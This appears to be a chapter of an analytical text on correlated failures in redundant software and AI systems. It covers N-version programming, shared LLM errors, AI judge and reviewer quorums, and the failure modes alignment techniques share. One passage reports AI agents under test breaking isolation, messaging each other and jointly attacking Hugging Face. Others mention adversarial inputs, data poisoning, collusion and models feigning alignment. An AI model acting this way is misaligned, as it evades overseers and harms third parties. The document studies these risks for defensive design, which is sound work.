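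Students at two universities worked separately to write programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program reads radar echoes as points on a plane, tests 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

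Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs on which at least two programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, but some students checked for only one of these angles. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue when numbers are rounded. Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault made each of the four programs fail between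 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one fail on the same input only eight times.

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, and the students named similar parts as the hardest. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already tested. They also defended the use of students, noting that the most experienced real-time programmer's version contained several of the shared faults. Supporters of multi-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it involved. The original paper concluded that multi-version systems may be less reliable than predicted by assuming that versions fail independently, not that such systems never work.

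### The experiment repeated with coding agents

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write, run and correct programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to agents instead of students. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations and asked each for one program. Twelve configurations produced no usable program, five programs crashed and four gave wrong results in the 200 acceptance tests. They then ran the other 48 programs on a million random inputs.

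Of these programs, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) mentions a second 2026 repetition with coding agents that also found substantial common-mode failure.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program needs to find the smallest circle that contains the points. Many agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they do not.

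Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation is convincing for a smaller group of failures, where the specification does not define how to measure an angle. It is less convincing for the errors involving circles, because "fits inside a circle of this radius" has only one meaning. The agents apparently understood the question and chose the wrong formula.

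Programs written in different languages or by different agents still often failed on the same inputs. Among pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs from different agent products. However, none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. Shape of Code's analysis of the data gives slightly different counts but reaches the same conclusion about whether the failures are independent.

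### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues then simulated majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that multi-version programming with coding agents is useful.

However, one program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. The other 47 failed on an average of about 173 inputs, while this one failed on 10,469. At that rate, a program has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, and a thousand tests would almost certainly have excluded it.

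The published figures also suggest how the remaining failures arose. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs contain the circle error and that it makes all of them fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three then fails on those inputs if it includes at least two of the 18, as 5,406 of the 17,296 groups do. This gives a mean of 130.96 failures across all groups, compared with the reported 130.99. If two other programs share ten further failing inputs, the calculation reproduces the mean to two decimal places, as well as the 429 shared failures and the 11,844 groups that never failed. Ron and colleagues do not give this breakdown, so it is an inference, but such a close match is hard to explain by chance.

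| Mean failures per million inputs, as inferred | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| From the shared error | 157 | 131 |
| From all other errors | 230 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

On this reading, voting removed almost all the errors that only one program made, but only a sixth of the failures caused by the shared error. Without the worst program, the average number of failures would fall from 173 for one program to between 120 and 140 for a group of three. A larger group would do better. On the 419 inputs, 30 of the 48 programs were right, so a vote among all 48 would return the correct result.

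Voting would have helped the students' programs much more. Knight and Leveson published how many programs failed together on each input, which allows the same calculation. A single program failed on 702 inputs on average, and a majority of three would have failed on 37. The 1986 data include one very unreliable program, but the improvement is at least eightfold even without it.

This is surprising, because shared failures were ten times as frequent as independence predicts in 1986 and less than four times as frequent in 2026. But an input counts once in that ratio, whether two programs fail on it or twenty. In 1986 most shared failures involved two to four of the 27 programs, so three programs picked at random would seldom include two that failed together. If the inference is right, 18 of the 48 agents' programs failed together on the 419 inputs. Those inputs would then have a difficulty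 of about 0.38 in Eckhardt and Lee's terms, which is high enough to make a vote of three nearly as unreliable on them as one program.

Both experiments used the same specification, so neither shows how often programs for other tasks would fail together. Ron and colleagues also generated only one program per configuration, and a second attempt might have avoided the circle error or introduced a new one.

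### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong options were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
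| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

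Random choice is a low baseline for comparison, because some wrong answers are easy for unrelated readers to choose. For example, they can all mistake a prominent subtotal on an invoice for the total. The figures therefore show how often wrong answers match, but not whether the models share a defect.

Two models from the same developer agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture, known only for the HuggingFace models, added 8 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, expected agreement rose from about 60% to 74% on Helm and by 5 points on HuggingFace.

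Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have got none. Not all of that gap is due to error, since unqualified applicants should rank low with every employer.

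### Adjusting for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA to correct for this. It compares the agreement observed between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

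Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and both be wrong on 4%. They would choose the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 75%, CAPA divides the excess agreement (0.097) by the largest possible excess (0.347), which gives 0.28. Zero means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure uses the probabilities a model assigns to all the options, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

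Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on two sets of questions, and harder questions explained little of the rise. The rise was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. However, CAPA's expected agreement is calculated as if all questions were equally difficult, so a positive value can also come from the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

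Mistakes in the answer keys could account for part of the trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions. A model that scores 70% has 300 recorded errors, of which at most 20 come from the key. A model that scores 95% has only 50 recorded errors, so those 20 could make up two fifths of them. Good models would give the same correct answer to these questions and be marked wrong, so their recorded errors would match more often as the models improved.

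Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the models' actual accuracy.

### Tests of newer models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested whether the pattern holds for newer judges, which compared two answers and chose the better one. On the RewardBench test, frontier judges, built on the most capable models, were more accurate than judges with openly available weights, but their errors overlapped more. Using judges from different companies did not reduce this overlap. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between judges in Google's Gemini family.

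The result was less clear on a second test, PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier judges were barely more accurate than the open models. A group of GPT, Claude and Grok judges still shared more errors than the open models, but a group of Gemini judges was close to them, at 0.32 compared with 0.29. The trend that Kim and Goel and their colleagues found continued on the first test but only partly on the second.

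The average correlation between the errors of frontier and open judges on RewardBench was only 0.07. The paper cites this as a reason to mix strong and weak models. The low figure may partly reflect the judges' different error rates, which limit how high the correlation can be. If one judge is wrong on 5% of comparisons and another on 30%, the correlation between their errors cannot exceed 0.35, even if the weaker judge is wrong every time the stronger one is. Weak judges also make more errors, so mixing them in helps only if the voting method gives their votes a suitable weight.

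Choosing models whose answers look different does not seem to reduce shared failures either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. The chance-adjusted rate of shared failure was 0.141 for the pairs whose outputs were closest in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs furthest apart. A measure based on how well a program could compress the models' outputs together did predict shared failure.

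### Pairs and whole groups

All these studies compare models in pairs, but a vote depends on the whole group. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs are not enough to determine how often all the models are wrong at once. For example, suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions. The table lists the models that are wrong on each question.

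| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

In both groups of three models, each model is wrong on two of the four questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. But a majority of the models is wrong on one question in the first group and on three in the second. All three models are wrong on the same question only in the first group.

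Any method that has to return one of the models' answers, such as voting or picking the best model for each question, fails when all the models are wrong. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems, and its 95% interval is 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may also reflect errors in the answer key, or correct answers that the automatic grader marked wrong because of their form. Chen had to replace an earlier grader whose accuracy figure for one model was off by 26 percentage points.

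The format of the questions also affects how often all models fail together. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without listing possible answers, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them. The rate was much lower in the multiple-choice version, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one model will often be right by luck. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often a whole group would fail on work without a list of options, such as invoices or summaries.

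Chen also compared groups with their best member. On a mixture of fairly easy tests, the best of 15 models got 92.3% right, and a perfect chooser, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, would have got 96.7%. On a harder test the figures were 85% and 97%. But none of the four automatic choosers Chen tried on the easier mixture achieved a meaningful part of the possible gain. The models often made different errors, but nothing in the question indicated which model to trust.

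### Forecasts and the shared outcome

Forecast errors need a different measure because a forecast is a probability rather than a right or wrong answer. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. It was about the same after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

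Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise". A common formula for averages seems to support this. Under the formula, n estimates with an average error correlation of ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) refers to the formula in a study of rough numerical estimates.

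A forecaster's error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If an event happens, all forecasts below 100% have a negative error, and if it doesn't, all forecasts above 0% have a positive one. The errors are therefore correlated even when the forecasters have nothing else in common.

Suppose the answer to half of all questions is yes, and two forecasters each have a private clue that is right 80% of the time. The clues are wrong independently of each other. Each forecaster gives yes an 80% chance when their clue points to yes and a 20% chance when it points to no. These forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Although the forecasters use separate evidence, their errors have a correlation of 0.64.

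These two forecasters together clearly provide more information than either one alone. When both say 80%, each clue gives odds of 4 to 1, which multiply to 16 to 1, so the real probability is 94%. The formula for averages doesn't account for this because it counts the event's unpredictability as an error the forecasters share.

The example is close to Spiro's data. The two imaginary forecasters would have a Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.16, and Spiro's three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. For calibrated forecasters with separate evidence, the error correlation is √(B₁B₂)/v, where B₁ and B₂ are their Brier scores and v is the variance of the outcomes. If half the outcomes are yes, v is 0.25 and the models' scores give an average correlation of 0.70. If only 35% were yes, the average would be 0.77, the value Spiro reports.

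This calculation is only a rough comparison, because the real models were not well calibrated. They probably share evidence and habits of reasoning, but the correlation of 0.77 and Spiro's comparison with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, are not good evidence that they do. The correlation also depends on accuracy. Two independent forecasters who each matched the Metaculus community's score of 0.084 would have an error correlation of only 0.34.

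A better test would compare forecasts only among questions with the same outcome. The forecasters in the example would then show no correlation, and any correlation that remained between the models would come from shared information or shared reasoning. Spiro does report a more direct sign of a common mistake, which is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts cannot remove this error because all three models err in the same direction.

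### Restarting damaged vision models

Researchers can deliberately damage computer vision models and observe how this affects a group of them. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues combined three vision models with a voter and a mechanism that regularly restarts one model from a safe copy. They assumed that the voter and the restart mechanism never fail.

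Wen and colleagues trained three different networks to recognize traffic signs, then changed some of the weights at random to imitate hardware faults or attacks. Average accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. On average, 44% of the images that one undamaged network misread were also misread by another. The researchers used these measurements in a mathematical model in which networks become damaged, stop working and restart over time.

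| Number of networks | Reliability without regular restarts | Reliability with regular restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Two networks appear to do better than three because the voter gives no output when the two disagree, and the calculation counts this as safe. In a car, a missing output can be dangerous. In the driving tests that followed, the car kept the same speed and steering whenever the voter found no agreement.

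The figures for three networks are also doubtful. For undamaged networks, the paper gives an error rate of 2.3% when two are running and 1.1% when three are. But the two-network system errs only when both networks are wrong, and two wrong networks are enough to make a majority of three wrong, so three networks must fail at least as often as an average pair. An earlier formula for dependent failures, which the paper also quotes, gives a majority of three an error rate of 5.9% with the measured overlap, hardly better than the 6.3% of one network. The paper's own formula multiplies one term by the error rate an extra time, which makes the result look much better.

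The driving tests used three sizes of one detector, YOLOv5, in a simulator. Wen and colleagues damaged the detectors one after another during runs of about 30 seconds, damaging a detector after eight seconds on average. The car collided in 33 of 40 runs without regular restarts, and in none with a restart every three seconds. On one route they also tried longer intervals, and collisions in five runs at each interval rose from none at three seconds to one at five seconds, two at seven and three at nine.

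All the cars in these tests had three detectors, so the difference shows the benefit of restarting rather than of voting. Restarts worked because the damage affected the running copy but not the stored one. If all three detectors had learned to mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post, a restart would have reloaded the same mistake.

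## Which shared causes make replicas fail together?

Counting shared failures shows how much protection a group of models gives. To prevent those failures, a designer also has to know where the common cause enters. The table lists six places where a common cause can enter, with an example of each from the invoice system. Some causes affect only replicas, while others also affect separately built models.

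| Where the cause enters | Example | What can remove it | What leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and base weights | Every model has learned to take the largest printed figure as the total | A conventional program or a person, for whatever they can check | More copies and, often, another company's model |
| Specification or prompt | The prompt does not say whether to subtract a deposit | A separately written specification, reviewed by the people who need the figure | Different models with the same prompt |
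| Serving provider | One faulty update reaches all the provider's servers | A copy that someone else hosts | A different model from the same provider |
| Hostile input | An attacker alters an invoice so that models misread it | A component that reads the invoice in a different way | More copies, or similar models |
| Messages between replicas | One copy persuades the others of a wrong total | Isolation until every copy has answered | Different models that can still exchange messages |
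| Evidence and tools used at run time | All the reviewers read one outdated purchase record | Separate sources of evidence | Different models that read the same source |

Ghanem gives a similar list for AI systems that write, defend and test software, and notes that components can share a cause to varying degrees. For example, two companies may train their models on much the same public text but refine them differently afterwards.

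### Training data and weights

Replicas of one model share everything it has learned, including its mistakes. Models with different weights can still pick up the same mistakes if developers train them on the same public text or train one on another's output.

Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. Ghanem attributes this to the models reproducing insecure habits from public code. But some mistakes are easy for anyone to make in C, so part of the overlap may come from the difficulty of the task, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts.

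A vote among models trained on similar data can favour a mistake they share. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites work on a "popularity trap", in which such models settle on the same plausible but wrong program. It also cites a study in which tests written by models concentrated on the mistakes that models typically make and neglected the more varied mistakes of human programmers. The paper treats this as further evidence of correlated errors, but such tests might still catch another model's mistakes, so the study is better evidence that their coverage is narrow.

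Conventional tools don't have this problem, because they aren't trained on the data. A program that monitors memory while other code runs can detect an overflow whichever model wrote the code. But the coverage of these tools is limited. They won't detect that a program lets the wrong employee approve a payment unless someone has specified who may approve it. Ghanem points out that even a mathematical proof that a program is correct depends on the program's specification and on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

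### The specification or prompt

Replicas can fail together when they share an ambiguous prompt. Suppose an invoice for 1,420 euros lists a deposit of 180 already paid, leaving 1,240 due. Given a prompt for "the total", every model may return 1,420 without misreading anything. If two people wrote the prompt separately, their models might disagree, which would reveal the ambiguity. But both writers could overlook the deposit, and only the people who need the figure can say which amount they want. Similarly, some of the coding agents in the repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together because their specification did not define how to measure an angle.

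A gap in the specification is often hard to distinguish from a mistake learned in training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of judges that score work against written criteria, language models and cheaper, faster decision models. Both kinds tended to be wrong in the same places. The criteria may have omitted conventions that the human raters knew, all the judges may have read the criteria too literally, or their training may have given them the same leanings. The data could not distinguish between these explanations.

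One result suggests that clearer instructions are not always enough. The maker of one decision model warns that the model may interpret negation and the scope of a rule too literally. Language models instructed to pay attention to both still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. A more direct test would be to add a missing convention to the criteria and check whether the shared errors disappear.

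A reviewer can also inherit mistakes from the conversation it joins. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares three reviewers: the same model in the same conversation, the same model in a new conversation, and a different model. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier discussion, which may contain the faulty reasoning, but keeps the weights. A different model has different weights but still works from the same task description.

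### The serving provider

When all copies of a model run on one company's servers, a single faulty update can reach every copy, as well as the company's other models. For example, switching among the three models affected by Anthropic's faulty TPU configuration would not have helped, but using the same model on another company's cloud would have. A second host can therefore protect against this kind of fault better than a second model, but it gives no protection if the developer sends the same faulty software to both hosts.

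### Hostile inputs

An attacker may be able to alter an invoice so that a model misreads it while a person sees nothing wrong, and other models may misread it too. Ghanem cites experiments by Demontis and colleagues in which attacks designed for one model also worked on others, depending on how much structure the models shared. In the worst cases, the second model misclassified everything. Models with different structures are therefore harder to defeat together than copies are.

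A component that works differently from a learned model, such as a person, gives more protection. Studies that Ghanem cites found that alterations of this kind influence people only when they have very little time to look, and even then far less than they influence models.

Attackers can also plant misleading examples in public training data. A second company's model gives little protection against this if its developers collected the same web pages.

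### Messages between replicas

Components with separate prompts and sources can still fail together if they exchange messages, because one can pass its mistake or plan to the others. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR warns that its data missed some of the activity and that it relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents to analyse the rest.

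A designer who treats agents as independent needs evidence that they cannot communicate. For a vote, the simplest protection is to collect every answer before any agent can see another's. Using different models does not help if they can read each other's messages.

### Evidence and tools consulted at run time

Many AI systems look things up before they answer, such as by searching the web, querying a database or reading a measurement from another program. If that source is wrong, a model can reason correctly and still give a wrong answer.

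*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) classified 1,497 errors that six commercial chatbots made on news questions over 14 days. In 33% of cases, the chatbot found a relevant source whose details differed from those of the intended one. For example, a chatbot asked about a Hindi news story might find an English article on the same subject and accurately report its different figure. In another 39%, the chatbot found nothing sufficiently relevant. The study does not show that several chatbots relied on the same article, so it does not measure shared failures. But most errors on these questions came from the search, so replacing the model without changing the search might leave them in place.

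*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to count shared causes. It covers systems in which several AI reviewers must approve an action, such as deleting a database, before a program carries it out.

Suppose five models review each payment and any three approvals release it. Three of the models read the same stored copy of the purchase orders, which still includes an order the company cancelled yesterday, while the other two have their own sources. If the outdated copy misleads those three into approving a payment for the cancelled order, their approvals release it even if the other two models reject it.

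He and Yu define the structural cut as the smallest number of root faults that between them reach enough reviewers to authorize an action. A root fault is an original cause, such as an outdated database, and it reaches every reviewer whose information depends on it. Each reviewer's own possible mistake also counts as a root fault, one that reaches only that reviewer. If D(c) is the set of reviewers that fault c reaches, and an action needs m approvals, then

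cut = size of the smallest set of faults whose sets D(c) together contain at least m reviewers

In the example, the cut is 1 because one fault reaches three reviewers. If all five reviewers had separate sources, the cut would be 3.

The cut depends on how far back the designer traces each source. Suppose two reviewers must both approve, and each queries a different interface. If the designer lists only faults in the interfaces, the cut is 2. If the designer also lists a database that both interfaces read, the cut falls to 1, because a fault in that database reaches both reviewers. He and Yu prove that finding another shared source can lower the cut but never raise it. An incomplete list therefore tends to make a group look safer than it is.

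### Why more reviewers may not help

A designer might try to fix the first example by adding reviewers with separate sources. The table shows how this and other changes affect the cut.

| Arrangement | Approvals needed | Structural cut |
|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers, three with the same source | 3 | 1 |
| Two more reviewers with separate sources | 3 | 1 |
| The same seven reviewers | 4 | 2 |
| The original five reviewers | 4 | 2 |
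| Five reviewers, after one of the three switches to its own source | 3 | 2 |

Adding reviewers while the number of approvals stays at three cannot raise the cut, which is the size of the smallest set of faults that can mislead enough reviewers to release the payment. Any set of faults that could mislead three of the original reviewers still can. For example, the three reviewers with the outdated copy can still release the payment, whatever the new reviewers decide. Adding reviewers can, however, lower the cut. If two reviewers already read a source and a new reviewer reads it too, a fault in that source alone can now mislead three.

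This rule applies when the number of approvals is fixed. Under majority voting, the number rises with the size of the group, so adding reviewers can help if they have separate sources. But when more approvals are required, it takes fewer mistaken reviewers to block a sound payment. The cut doesn't measure this risk because it includes only the faults that could authorize a wrong action.

### What the cut guarantees

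He and Yu prove that authorizing an unsafe action takes at least as many root faults as the cut, which is the smallest number of listed faults that together reach at least m reviewers. Authorizing the action takes m approvals, all of which are wrong because the action is unsafe. If every wrong approval comes from a fault on the list, the active faults must together reach at least m reviewers, so their number is at least the cut.

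The proof therefore assumes that the designer's list covers the cause of every wrong approval and includes every path from a cause to a reviewer. To make this assumption more realistic, He and Yu propose a control program that checks the cut twice. Before the vote, it chooses reviewers whose planned sources are separate enough. After the vote, it examines records of what each reviewer actually read, treats unknown sources as shared, and blocks the action if the cut is too small. The designers must then change the reviewers, their sources or the voting rule and hold a new vote. False or incomplete records can still make shared sources look separate.

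He and Yu support the idea with proofs and simulations, but not with tests on real models. For the simulations, they set in advance the probability that a reviewer exposed to a fault would approve the unsafe action. At one setting, this probability was 94%. By the earlier formula for three versions, at least two of three exposed reviewers would then approve the action about 99% of the time.

In the main comparison, a group of three needed two approvals, and one source was always faulty.

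| Simulated group | Unsafe actions authorized | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one shared source | 97.3% | 1 |
| Three models, one shared source | 96.8% | 1 |
| One model, three separate sources | 6.7% | 2 |
| Three models, three separate sources | 6.7% | 2 |

Separate sources also made the reviewers disagree in 91% of cases instead of 26%. An operator could use that disagreement as a warning.

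However, the "different models" were only labels in the simulation, so it could not show whether real models differ in how readily they accept faulty data, or whether one of them would detect a suspicious measurement. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks to test this on real models but have not run them. In one task, a monitoring service falsely reports that nobody is using a database, while two other sources show that it is in use. Either of these two sources is enough reason to reject deleting the database.

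The simulations tested only faults in the sources, not faults in the model's weights. If one fault in the weights could mislead every copy, three copies with separate sources would again have a cut of 1. The simulations therefore don't show that separate sources generally matter more than separate models.

The cut also does not measure probability. Suppose two reviewers must both approve a decision, and they share one database that is outdated for one decision in a million. Their cut is 1. Two reviewers with separate sources have a cut of 2, but if each source is independently outdated for one decision in 100, both are outdated for one in 10,000. Both reviewers in the group with the larger cut would then see misleading evidence 100 times as often.

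### Choosing reviewers by measured correlation

*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, an earlier paper by the same authors (He and Yu, 2026), relies on past errors instead of a list of causes. It describes a program that selects reviewers whose failures have a low measured correlation. Suppose two reviewers were each wrong on 10 of 100 past payments. The correlation is 0 if they shared one error, as independence would predict, 0.44 if they shared five, and 1 if they shared all ten. The program refuses to pair two reviewers whose correlation exceeds a limit, which is lower for riskier actions. If two reviewers use the same family of models and there is no better evidence, the program treats their errors as highly correlated.

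He and Yu tested the system on 500 invented changes to computer infrastructure, such as deleting backups or opening a database to the internet. A single AI reviewer approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes in the test set, while the full system approved 0.3%, or about two in 600 trials. A group of copies of one small model approved 21.0%, no better than the single reviewer.

Besides choosing reviewers by correlation, the full system differed in giving them specialized roles, weighting their votes and letting some of them veto an action. When all the reviewers received general instructions instead of specialized roles, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from telling each reviewer what to look for.

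The researchers then resampled the results to simulate different levels of correlation. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% at a correlation of 0 to 8.4% at a correlation of 1. The limit on correlation therefore matters, but the system had little data to enforce it with. It estimated correlations from 100 scenarios in three fields, or about 33 per field. A reviewer that errs one time in ten would make only about three mistakes in 33 scenarios. Even if two reviewers never failed together in those 33, their true rate of joint failure could be as high as about 9%.

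*Semantic Quorum Assurance* acknowledges that correlations between pairs can also miss failures that appear only when three or more reviewers are wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. But the best voting method depended on whether most of the judges shared an error or only a smaller group did, which an average cannot show. The paper recommends using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes and choose the voting method before applying it to new cases.

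Past errors reveal only the causes that were active at the time. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, every reviewer receives the same evidence file, which the agent proposing the change compiled. Each reviewer also gets its own view of the current system, which may expose a false entry in the file, but one control program collects all these views. If the shared evidence was correct in every past case, the measured correlation cannot be used to predict what will happen when the evidence is wrong. The measurements can also go out of date when a provider updates a model.

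Designers can examine a system's structure to find a source that replicas share before it has ever failed, but they will find only the dependencies they know to look for. Measuring how the replicas' errors correlate can reveal shared mistakes whose cause nobody understands, such as a bad habit learned in training, once those mistakes appear in the data. A designer could use both methods to cover known and unknown dependencies.

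### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

Alignment techniques are methods meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Developers can combine several in the hope that one works when another fails, a strategy called defence in depth. Some of these techniques are meant to prevent catastrophes that have never happened, so there are no records from which to measure how often they would fail together.

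Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, used their own judgement instead. They examined seven techniques and considered whether each could fail under seven conditions:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, for example in lost performance.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: a model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
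- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat the technique.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas.
- Evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalization: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

The next table gives the verdicts from their summary.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
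|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | All except cost and collusion |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another model rates the answers using written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | All except deception, with cost unclear |
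| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception and generalization |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Cost, with capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, which then learn from the combined result | Cost and generalization |

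They conclude that relying only on the first three techniques, which are cheap and fit current training methods, is high-risk because every condition that may defeat learning from human feedback may also defeat the other two. They recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, since the two have mostly different weaknesses. They consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising but expensive.

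He and Yu's cut can be applied to this table, although Dung and Mai do not do so. If safety fails only when every technique fails, the first three techniques together have a cut of 1. The recommended pair also has a cut of 1, because dangerous generalization may defeat both debate and representation engineering. All seven techniques together would have a cut of only 2, because dangerous generalization may defeat six of them and cost may rule out the seventh, Scientist AI.

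Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and present it mainly to show that such comparisons are possible. Their summary does not always match the rest of the paper. It marks representation engineering as vulnerable to dangerous generalization, but in the discussion they write that deception is its only weakness among the conditions where they compare it with debate. The summary also marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the analysis they write that it may be prone to both.

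Experts can suggest which techniques to test together, but their judgement does not establish the probability that the techniques fail together. They list a condition if it creates a "non-negligible" chance of failure, which might mean 1% for one technique and 90% for another. Two techniques with the same weakness may also fail in different cases. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the programs with the same cosine fault usually failed in different cases.

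Researchers could already replace some of the judgements with measurements. Dung and Mai infer that learning from AI feedback would not prevent emergent misalignment, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company used it on the models in the original study. Researchers could train otherwise similar models with each alignment technique, give them all the same narrow training on insecure code, and count how often they misbehave on the same questions. They cannot yet run a comparable test for a sudden jump to capabilities that no system has, so they will have to rely on judgement for longer there.

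## How can these failures be sorted by kind?

Engineers can classify a failure, such as a payment system reporting a wrong total, by its cause, by how it looked from outside, or by the project stage that introduced the fault. Published schemes differ in which of these they record, and several mix them in one list. A designer of a redundant system also needs to know whether the failure came with a warning, whether every observer saw the same thing, and whether the other replicas had the same failure.

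### Cause, intention and stage of development

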